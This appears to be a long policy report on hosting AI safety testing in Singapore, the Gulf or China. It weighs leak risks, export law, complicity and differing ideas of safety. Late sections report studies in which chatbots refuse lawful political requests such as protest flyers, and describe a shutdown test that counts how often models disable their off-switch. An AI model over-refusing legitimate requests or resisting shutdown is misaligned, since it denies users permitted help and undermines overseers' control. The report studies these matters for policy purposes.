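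They rate four areas of research against these dangers. Verification means ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions. Infrastructure is shared computers and software. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
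|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly contain what everyone already knows, although states sometimes bend international standards to their own advantage. Verification can be limited to facts that both sides have agreed to reveal. But inspectors in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a partner might build a backdoor into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find faults.

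Infrastructure is riskier to share because computers meant for safety research can also train harmful systems. Evaluations of biological or cyber risk contain specialist knowledge, and testers need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. One such technique, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks and is now in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A rival that learns a technique like this from a joint test can use it to improve its own models.

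No area rates worse than moderate on any risk. There is also a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

The ratings, however, are expert judgements that nobody has checked against actual leaks. They also date from April 2025. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models' biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts. A joint biological test would probably reveal more now than it would have in April 2025.

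China is the only US rival among the candidates, so the ratings apply to it most directly. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 needs a shared definition of an incident, which is low-risk protocol work. Joint testing for biological weapons would be among the riskiest things the two countries could do.

Information passing through Singapore to China is a greater danger than Singapore overtaking the United States. Most of Singapore's current work carries little security risk. The international network of institutes used Singapore's testing software, Project Moonshot, alongside Inspect in a 2024 trial. Multilingual testing is a form of evaluation, but testing whether a model leaks customer data in Malay requires no knowledge of weapons.

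The Gulf states mainly offer computing power, which could be diverted to other uses. But American companies already plan to install far more chips there than safety research would need, so a small research cluster would add almost nothing to that risk.

### Branches and host-run institutes

In a joint project, each side decides what to bring, and the partners can watch each other. Bucknall and colleagues think a partner who misused a model during joint testing would be unlikely to go completely unnoticed. A foreign branch can also operate without the head office's secrets, but then it cannot replace the head office after a political shock. To take over the testing of unreleased American models, it would need the unpublished tests, access to the models and staff who knew earlier results. The host state could get at these without a backdoor by hiring the staff or using its legal powers over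 them.

A branch also trains people who go on to work for local companies. Microsoft founded a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a major advance in machine learning. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI developer 01.AI. A safety branch in Beijing would probably lose staff to local companies in the same way. These departures could also have a benefit, since a developer that hires a good tester may release safer models.

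A host-run institute starts without Western secrets, but no Western partner sees what its government does with what it learns. An institute that becomes good at finding software flaws with AI gives its government a possible weapon. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders. The Emirati testing lab is hard to place in that scheme because the government's Cyber Security Council helped to launch it. An American developer could not easily tell whether the lab wanted a model for testing or for the state's own operations. The British institute also works closely with security agencies, and American developers have accepted that largely because Britain is an ally.

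### The dual-use objection

Research that makes a model do what its operator wants is useful to any operator, including a censor. Ball and Hackemann (2026) make this case in *Position* against their own field, alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, and about half concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre the same way they train it to refuse bomb-making instructions. If a foreign group helps a Chinese company make refusals harder to bypass, it will be harder to get either bomb-making instructions or an account of the massacre from the company's model.

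Safety tools could also be misused for surveillance. Software that checks an AI agent's messages for signs of a plot could, with some changes, check people's messages for the same thing. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists cheaper monitoring and repression of dissent among the main risks of AI.

The usual reply is that most of these methods are already public, though how well this reply holds depends on the method. Bucknall and colleagues show that Chinese researchers have been American AI safety researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors since 2017. Chinese censorship of chatbots also began without a foreign safety office.

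Interpretability methods find the patterns inside a model that correspond to particular ideas. A safety team might use one to weaken the pattern that appears when a model is about to deceive someone. A censor could use the same method to weaken the pattern for Tiananmen, which might be harder for users to notice than a flat refusal. But researchers usually publish such methods, and a government with its own developers can apply them without help from a foreign office. Chinese companies also already have simpler tools, such as keyword filters on training data. And auditors could use the method to find out what a model is hiding. Together, these points are a fairly strong reply to the concern about misuse of this kind of work, though a resident team would still pass on skills that are slow to learn from papers.

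A biological-risk test might ask a model to correct a failed step in growing a virus, then compare its answer with an expert's. The testers can publish the general design and the final score, but they will withhold the questions and expert answers, which together could show a weapons programme which steps are hard and how to get past them. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that a precise measure of a dangerous ability helps anyone trying to build a model with that ability. The publication of other testing methods doesn't make this material safe to release. A foreign site might be able to run the test in a sealed computing environment, where the model and the test data meet without either side seeing the other's material. Early trials suggest that such environments can keep test data private, but they don't stop staff from remembering the test material they wrote.

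Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, and their examples include political pressure on developers in the United States. Their argument is better used to decide what work an office abroad should do than to rule out having one.

### American rules on what staff may handle

American export rules treat published material, weights and access differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules exempt widely disseminated software, so a group can generally send its published tools to Singapore. Giving a foreigner access to controlled weights probably counts as an export even inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export" to the person's home country, so a laboratory in San Francisco can need a licence to share the weights with a foreign colleague in the same office.

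Whether access over the internet counts as an export is disputed. The order of June 2026 treated it as one, but Harvard Law Review considers that a strained reading, because users see only the answers and never the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three Commerce Department opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 said remote use of software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department the power on which the order relied. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which left the legal question open.

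Universities also usually require academics who work with partners in a rival country to look for military links, consult sanctions lists and ask whether anyone could misuse the results. Bucknall and colleagues note that few of these checks consider the particular technology involved. A university could therefore approve a respectable partner without considering the risk of sharing a jailbreak with it.

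Strict rules also create security risks. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. Chatham House argues that denying foreign safety institutes access to American models weakens the evidence base without making the United States better prepared for an international crisis.

### Who gets to test

Developers give some foreign testers more access than others, and Washington influences who gets it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Britain was already testing Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, while EU authorities knew almost nothing about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the British institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and that the EU's cyber-security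 agency also lacked access to it.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It said this was "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Britain got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. South Korea's institute also felt exposed after the June order. Its head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

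The White House backed down quickly, which is somewhat reassuring, but a new institute in Singapore or Abu Dhabi would have less standing to argue than Britain's did. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by The Next Web, called any British AI strategy that relies on the country's own institute beyond the next two years "unserious". If McBride is even partly right, a foreign site that depends on early access is a poor hedge, even if its security is good.

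### What can go abroad cheaply

Protocols, incident definitions, verification research and tests in other languages can be shared with Singapore or the Gulf at little security risk, and much of this work is possible with Chinese partners too. Testing open-weight models is nearly as safe. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so the host can already download whatever the testers are using. The findings are more sensitive than the model, because a developer can't recall downloaded copies to fix a fault, as it could fix a model on its own servers. A jailbreak for those copies will work for as long as people keep them.

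These only partly overlap with the functions that a hedge most needs to save. Standards and published tools already exist in many places and would survive an American collapse without much help. Testing unreleased models for biological and cyber dangers is much easier to lose, and it also involves the most sensitive material and depends most on American permission.

In the worked example, with usability at 0.8, a site in the host country reduces expected loss by 0.030L more than a second Western site does, where L is the loss from having no usable capacity. If holding sensitive findings there adds a 10 per cent chance of a leak that would do damage equal to 30 per cent of L, the expected harm is also 0.030L, which cancels the host site's advantage. Keeping those findings out of the country avoids this harm but lowers usability, and if usability drops below about 0.59, the host site reduces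 expected loss by less than the second Western site does.

An office restricted to low-risk work would therefore have to meet about three-fifths of the need after a Western failure. It might manage that if the main worry is AI agents that misbehave after release, since incident records and tests of public models would be very useful. It would fall well short if the bigger concern is the information about viruses that the next unreleased model could provide. In that case, a funder would do better to keep a second copy of the tests in an allied democracy. A team in Singapore could still maintain the necessary skills by practising on open-weight models, in case a developer later let it test something newer.

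## Legitimacy: who may host and who is bound by the results

A safety institute under an autocratic government could do honest work and still struggle to get anyone to act on it. People who call such an institute illegitimate may mean that its host has no right to rule, that foreigners were wrong to help set it up, or that others have no reason to accept its findings. An institute can be open to one of these complaints without being open to the rest.

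### One warning from three cities

Suppose a team in Singapore, Abu Dhabi or Beijing finds that a new open-weight model can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital network, and publishes its prompts, the model's answers and its scoring rules. The model is equally dangerous wherever the team works, and anyone who downloads it can repeat the test. Readers can therefore have good reason to accept a warning from a team in Beijing even if they think the Communist Party has no right to govern China.

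Whether the team acted rightly is a separate question from whether its warning is true. If it got its permit by helping the police test a surveillance system, it acted wrongly, but the warning is still true. A team in London works under an elected government and may have wronged nobody, but readers should still doubt its results if the model's developer paid for the test and chose which results to publish.

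*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes an institution's right to rule from a widespread belief that it has that right. Ruling here means making rules and penalizing those who break them. An evaluator that only publishes warnings does not rule in this sense, so it needs to be credible but does not need a right to rule. It would need that right if governments agreed to keep any model that failed its tests off their markets. A Californian developer could then lose sales because of a test by an institute in Abu Dhabi, and could fairly ask what gave the institute that authority.

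### The objection from complicity

Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) examines the many ways of being involved in other people's wrongdoing, some worse than others. Chiara Lepora has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that often has to deal with brutal governments. Lepora and Goodin's later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to someone else's wrongdoing. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it, while people whose involvement has no effect are less than complicit.

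Someone can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's aims. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the theory to fertility doctors whose clinics push unproven treatments. They explain that a person is complicit only if they contribute voluntarily and know, or are at fault for not knowing, that they are contributing and that the situation is wrong. How complicit they are depends on factors such as how central, close and reversible their contribution is. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on the book, also lists how bad the wrong itself is.

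Applied to a safety office abroad, the objection has four premises:

1. A respected foreign group lends credit to the government that hosts it.
2. That credit makes the government stronger or helps it get something it wants.
3. The government commits serious wrongs with that strength, and the group knows it.
4. The benefits of the group's work do not excuse its contribution.

The first premise is plausible, since governments rarely invite foreign researchers in secret. Singapore's investment agency publicised FAR.AI's new office, for example.

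The second is harder to establish. The UAE's government can help build Stargate UAE and does not need ten researchers to stay in power. But there is at least one specific way researchers could contribute to surveillance there. MBRSG argued that a safety institute would help the country meet the security terms of its American chip deal. If foreign researchers made that institute credible, its credibility brought in more chips, and the police used some of them for surveillance, the researchers would have played a small and distant part in that surveillance.

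The third premise holds better for some hosts than for others. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies. The office has made no comparable finding about Singapore.

The fourth premise does not follow from Lepora and Goodin's theory. Stanbury and colleagues explain that a knowing contribution to wrongdoing is always a reason for blame, but other considerations can outweigh it. Oskar Schindler, for example, ran factories for the Nazi war economy and saved more than a thousand Jewish workers by doing so. Blame also depends heavily on how contributors respond. They can challenge the wrong, reduce their own part in it, or at least declare it and explain why they stay. A safety office could refuse all police work and publish every request from the host government.

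Aid workers have faced much harder versions of this choice. Goodin and Lepora's *Grading Complicity in Rwandan Refugee Camps* examines the camps that followed the 1994 genocide, where some of the killers controlled the aid. In 2014 Myanmar's government told MSF to leave Rakhine state, where MSF had treated wounded members of the persecuted Rohingya minority. MSF chose to stay in the rest of the country, where it was treating up to 35,000 people for HIV, though some within MSF thought that keeping quiet about Rakhine made it complicit in the killings. MSF could not move its patients, but a safety group can usually test a model elsewhere, so it would have a weaker excuse for silence.

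### Global stakes and missing consent

Supporters of placement can reply that a dangerous model threatens people everywhere, including people the host government mistreats. If an office in Abu Dhabi helps prevent a catastrophe, the small boost it gives the regime's reputation seems acceptable.

The strength of that reply depends on how much difference the office makes. *The Protection of Civilians and ethics of humanitarian governance* traces many disputes about complicity to disagreement about the alternatives and what would happen if nobody acted. In the worked example, the host site's advantage over a second Western site was only about a quarter of its advantage over having no second site. If an allied democracy would take the same team, only the smaller advantage can be weighed against the contribution to repression.

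Another reply is that a field run entirely from the West also has a legitimacy problem. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have about 1.1 billion people, or 13 per cent of humanity. Their institutes make choices that affect everyone else, such as which dangers to test for and in which languages. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge the general problem that the consent of democratic states makes an institution answerable to those states' citizens, which may even work against the world's poorest people because democracies tend to be richer.

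But they also hold that an illegitimate government cannot confer legitimacy by consenting. An institute in Abu Dhabi would add the agreement of the emirate's rulers but would not show that anyone else in the UAE had agreed. The argument from consent is therefore a much better reason to build safety capacity in India or Brazil than in the UAE. It gives some support to building capacity in Singapore, whose institute tests models in languages that Western institutes neglect, because an institute can serve people's interests without their consent.

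### What a host would have to satisfy

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. It has three parts:

- Democratic states that respect rights should give the institution their continuing consent.
- The institution should not persist in violating basic human rights, should provide benefits that no feasible alternative provides much better, and should follow its own procedures and goals.
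- It should give outsiders the information they need to check all this and to argue for changes in its aims.

These are not strict conditions, and an institution that falls short on one may make up for it on others.

The standard applies to the institution and not directly to its host, so an honest institute in Abu Dhabi could in principle meet it. That would be difficult, partly because an international body's members can discredit it, as happened to the UN's human rights commission, which Libya chaired in 2003. The standard also relies on independent groups that collect information and criticise. Keohane later adapted it, in an address to a conference on areas of limited statehood, for places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. The Gulf states and China lack only the democratic public, and their strong governments can stop local critics from checking an institute's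 work, so the checking would have to come from abroad.

*The Law of Peoples* (1999), by the American philosopher John Rawls, bears on the choice of host. It argues that liberal societies should treat some non-democratic ones, which Rawls called "decent", as equals. A decent people has no aggressive aims and protects basic human rights, including life, personal property, some freedom of conscience and freedom from forced labour. Its officials sincerely believe that the law serves a common good. It also consults its members through groups that represent them, allows dissent, and gives dissenters a serious answer. Rawls classed governments that respect human rights but give their people no meaningful say separately, as benevolent absolutism.

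Singapore comes closest to meeting both standards. A ministry had to answer Kenneth Tiong's question about frontier models, which resembles the consultation Rawls had in mind. Detention without trial counts against Singapore, but probably not enough to disqualify it. Its institute also runs joint tests with Japan, Canada and South Korea. Because these democratic states are free to stop, Singapore has something close to their continuing consent.

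The UAE is a benevolent absolutism at best. Foreign workers make up nearly nine-tenths of its residents and have no political representation, though they may not count as members of the people in Rawls's sense. In 2024 UN experts described reports that the UAE was arming a militia in Sudan as credible. The UAE denies this, but if it is true, the UAE may also fail Rawls's condition on aggressive aims. Qatar and Saudi Arabia have advisory councils whose members the ruler appoints. Rawls did not require elections, but appointees may be unable to speak for anyone against the ruler.

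China fails Rawls's test on human rights because of Xinjiang, whatever one thinks of its forms of consultation. A Chinese laboratory could still satisfy parts of Buchanan and Keohane's standard. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published both its risk framework and its test results. Rawls was writing about how peoples should treat each other, so failing his test does not rule out limited scientific work with China, just as the Soviet Union's record did not stop the United States from sharing designs for nuclear locks. Failing the test is a much better reason not to give a Chinese body authority over other countries' models.

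### The Amodei memo

In a message leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that Amodei accepted that this would "enrich dictators" and called it "a real downside". He thought it very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he also admitted that investors might gain some soft power over the company.

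Amodei weighed these costs against the capital available in the Middle East, which he put at $100 billion or more. He argued that without it Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. Kurko adds that the investments were to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial". In terms of the complicity objection, Amodei accepted that Anthropic would help make dictators richer, tried to limit what else they got, and denied that the contribution was wrong overall. His argument works only if a stronger Anthropic makes the world better off, and Anthropic's staff are more likely to believe that than its critics are.

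Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the plan with Anthropic's earlier refusal of Saudi money, and The Decoder quoted Amodei's earlier statement that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI. Amodei had expected accusations of hypocrisy and treated them as a "Comms Headache". The accusations returned in 2026, when Anthropic published a policy paper urging democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Biddle (2026) objected in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* that the paper did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. The stake belongs to MGX, an investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, who has a record of involvement in surveillance.

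Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in its $13 billion round in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). MGX co-led the next round in February (Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet*, 2026). Both funds then joined a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI (Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026). By November, MGX had made $20 billion from Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

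The downside Amodei conceded has therefore turned out to be very large. It is less clear that Anthropic needed the money. Zawya lists ten other firms that led or co-led the $65 billion round, including Singapore's GIC, so turning down the Gulf funds would probably have hurt Anthropic less in 2026 than in 2025. There is no public sign that either fund has steered the company's decisions, though soft power of the kind Amodei described would be hard to detect.

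A safety office in Abu Dhabi would earn its host far less than $20 billion and might well cost the host money. But it would be a more visible endorsement, and the first premise of the complicity objection is about endorsement.

### Courts, parliaments and companies

People deciding whether to act on a test result are more likely to ask whether the host could have changed it than to work through Rawls's political philosophy. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that refuses inspection to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, which gives the buyer good reason to assume the worst.

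Doubts of this kind weaken an all-clear much more than a warning. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and an honest test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous is then about 82 per cent after a warning and under 3 per cent after an all-clear. If the host secretly turns half of all warnings into all-clears, the chance of danger after a warning stays at 82 per cent, but the chance after an all-clear rises to about 12 per cent. An all-clear for Claude from Abu Dhabi, Doha or Singapore would be especially doubtful, because their state funds have invested in Anthropic. A host could also invent warnings about a rival's products, which is the main worry about Chinese tests of American models.

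American federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence partly by asking whether others can test the method and how often it goes wrong. The usual criteria do not include the expert's home government. But the other side will want to question the expert, and a Chinese evaluator under an exit ban could not leave China to testify. China's Data Security Law also requires official approval before anyone gives a foreign court data stored in China. An evaluator from Singapore or Abu Dhabi could normally travel to the United States and testify.

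Legislators can ignore a finding even if no rule of evidence excludes it. Texas A&M's decision to leave Qatar soon after a disputed accusation suggests that a foreign partnership can easily become politically awkward. Companies are probably the easiest to persuade, because a developer that receives a working jailbreak can test it within minutes and fix the fault without saying who found it.

Open data and replication can remove most of the doubt about a test of an open-weight model, because a sceptic in London can rerun it. They help less when the reported result is that the model is safe. Repeating a published test can show that the testers reported it honestly, but not that they looked in the right places or published everything they found. One remedy for withheld results is to announce every test before running it. If the host can then withhold results but not fake them, and withholds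 only warnings, a missing result implies the same 82 per cent chance of danger as a published warning. In practice, results are sometimes late for innocent reasons, so a missing result would be weaker evidence of danger.

Replication is hardest for tests that use secret biological questions or unreleased models. A trusted institute in a third country could hold a sealed copy of the questions and repeat a random sample of the tests, but it would need the developer's permission to use the model.

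Suppose outsiders can rerun 50 per cent of a host site's findings, and can act on 90 per cent of those but only 30 per cent of the rest. The site's usability is then 0.60, just above the 0.59 at which the host site matched a second Western site in the worked example. If outsiders can rerun only 40 per cent of the findings, usability falls to 0.54 and the Western site is the better choice.

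## Whether the host means the same thing by safety

A host government can choose what an institute tests for without interfering with its results. If the government treats criticism of its ministers as a danger, honest evaluators may spend most of their time testing for such criticism. Their work would then be of little use to anyone who needed to replace a Western team that tests AI models for biological weapons risks.

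### Dangers, values and control

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus, then asks for a leaflet announcing a lawful protest. Officials in Washington and Beijing would both want it to refuse the first request, so they agree on at least one danger to prevent. They would disagree about the leaflet because they want models to follow different values. If the police then told the developer to change the model's answers, the dispute would be about who controls the model. The same dispute can arise within one country. Anthropic and the Pentagon both want to keep AI away from terrorists, but they disputed whether a company may forbid military uses.

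Governments agree fairly often on the dangers of AI. At the 2023 summit in Britain, China, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE joined the United States and the European Union in warning of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, especially in cyber-security and biotechnology. Their declaration did not settle what models should say about politics or who should have final authority over them.

The September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, touches on all three subjects. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes Chen's first warning, that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". According to Sacks, Chen wrote that hostile forces were using AI to invent political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which he called cognitive warfare. He also named Claude Mythos and an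 OpenAI model as signs that attackers could soon find software flaws much faster, a worry Western intelligence agencies had raised in June. A day later China's internet regulator released its new framework, which lists loss of control as a core risk.

The Chinese state therefore shares two of the West's main fears, but its security minister, Chen, puts the party's hold on power first. He repeats Xi Jinping's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). He also says that AI should serve the well-being of all humanity, a statement that could appear in almost any Western charter. Governments can easily agree to wording that general while meaning different things by it.

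### China's core-values rule

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services for the public to "uphold core socialist values". The Communist Party chose these twelve values, which include patriotism and harmony but also freedom and democracy, and it decides what they mean in practice. The same article of the rules bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator before release.

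The filing includes a test, described in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). A developer submits 2,000 questions, and the model must handle at least 90 per cent of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless questions. Developers probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model can pass while refusing many harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the process.

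The questions cover discrimination, commercial violations, other people's rights and reliability as well as core values. None of these categories is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. A model can also pass overall despite weak results in some categories. If half of the 2,000 questions were political and a model handled all of those correctly, it could fail 200 of the other 1,000 and still reach 90 per cent. Foreign readers would need the results for each category to know whether a model rated "safe" was safe in their sense.

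Enforcement continues after release. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the regulator had companies, including the developer Baichuan, tighten their data rules and political filters. Developers also compete on Chinese benchmarks that include official political views. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) found that DeepSeek, Tencent and others advertise scores in the 80s or 90s on two of them.

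### Harmony in Singapore, ambition in the Gulf

Singapore's parliament adopted five "shared values" in 1991, among them "consensus, not conflict" and "racial and religious harmony". A 2025 law lets the home affairs minister order people to stop spreading content that threatens racial harmony. A chatbot that wrote abuse about Malays would fail a safety test in Singapore and most Western tests too. Political cases are harder. Singapore limits how many flats each ethnic group may occupy in a public housing block. If a model declined to write a leaflet against those quotas, a Singaporean official might call the refusal prudent, while a British one might call it censorship. But Singapore has no equivalent of China's core-values filing, and its institute's multilingual tests address problems that Western developers also want to fix.

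Gulf governments talk about AI mainly as a route to growth and influence. The UAE wants to be a world leader in AI by 2031. Its 2024 charter on AI lists principles such as safety, privacy and human oversight, and Saudi Arabia's ethics principles refer to both human rights and cultural values. Both texts are close to Western ones, but other laws limit how an institute could apply them. Emirati media rules require respect for religion and the state's symbols, with fines of up to a million dirhams, about $270,000. An institute in Abu Dhabi could test for cyber-attacks without risking a breach of those rules, but it would have much more trouble publishing a test of whether the Falcon models will criticise the country's rulers.

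### Measurements of censorship and slant

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, in 100 separate conversations each. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and counted the answers in which material about China displaced material about the country in question. A question about how Australia views the world order produced praise for the Chinese Communist Party's leadership.

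| Test | Language | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, activity set in China | English | 86.1% refused | 22.9% refused |
| Liu and colleagues, same activity in a foreign democracy | English | 24.0% refused | 0.0% refused |
| Pan and Xu, questions on Chinese politics | Chinese | 10% to 60% refused | 0% to 2.8% refused |
| CEIAS, ten most sensitive topics | English | 24% displaced | Not tested |
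| CEIAS, ten most sensitive topics | Mandarin | 59% displaced | Not tested |

Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models were most likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. The models refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24 per cent of requests to express support. They also refused 42 per cent of requests for criticism that involved no organising, although three of the four classified such criticism correctly 95 per cent of the time when asked. Over-cautious compliance by developers is one plausible explanation for these refusals.

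None of these studies proves that regulation caused the refusals. Pan and Xu come closest, because the gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive topics, and the Chinese model released before the 2023 rules refused least. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones, Chinese models as a group showed no statistically significant extra caution on the political ones. The CEIAS experiment used Claude to score the answers, ran each question once and reached the models through an intermediary that may have changed their instructions.

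Counting refusals also misses many answers that avoid the request or leave out sensitive facts. The models in Liu and colleagues' test avoided the request without refusing in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese, against 2 per cent in English. For example, they pointed the user to official channels. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found few outright refusals by DeepSeek, but sensitive facts in its reasoning were often missing from its final answers.

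The US government runs its own tests of how closely Chinese models follow Beijing's line. By July 2025 the State and Commerce Departments had a standard set of questions for this in Chinese and English, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). In September CAISI, the American testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 as 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese. In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, and the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because the questions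 changed.

CAISI's score counts only agreement with Chinese talking points, so it can reveal a slant towards Beijing but can't show that an American model is neutral. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek report to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which gives Chinese readers a reason to dismiss the report as trade policy. The university studies use different methods and reach similar conclusions, so the basic finding is probably sound. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no censorship score.

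American models have a milder version of the problem. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, nearly all American, from an internet address in Australia. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments that restrict speech, and 14 per cent of similar requests about freer countries. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Saudi Arabia's crown prince but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so developers can evidently avoid the pattern.

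Training data may be part of the cause. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an American open-weight model on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news. Osmonbekov reports that the model then gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80 per cent of the time. A Western institute can therefore miss a foreign government's influence on the American models it tests, especially if it tests only in English.

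### Is technical safety work neutral about values?

How much safety engineering varies between governments depends on the task. Supporters of placement can argue that it works the same under any government, as bridge engineering does, so the host's idea of safety doesn't matter much.

To measure whether a model resists shutdown, testers give it a long task, tell it partway through that they will switch it off, and count how often it disables the switch. Teams in Beijing and London should get the same count from the same set-up, and both want it close to zero. But shutdown stops being a politically neutral goal when someone has to decide whose order the model should obey. For example, a ministry might order a newspaper's AI system to stop during an election while the editor tells it to carry on. A developer who trains models to obey every official will get excellent shutdown scores, but those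 models will also be useful to a dictator.

Refusing to help with pathogens is almost as neutral, since all the candidate states and the United States have joined the treaty banning biological weapons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. A Chinese evaluator could run the same test and want the same improvement. Disagreements would be about exceptions, such as whether a vaccine researcher or a military laboratory should get a version that refuses less.

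But parties that agree on the goal may not put equal effort into it. GLM-5, an earlier version of the same model, gave answers dominated by China to 62 per cent of CEIAS's most sensitive questions in Mandarin. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that Chinese developers have worked harder on political answers than on biological ones. An institute that followed its government's priorities might do the same.

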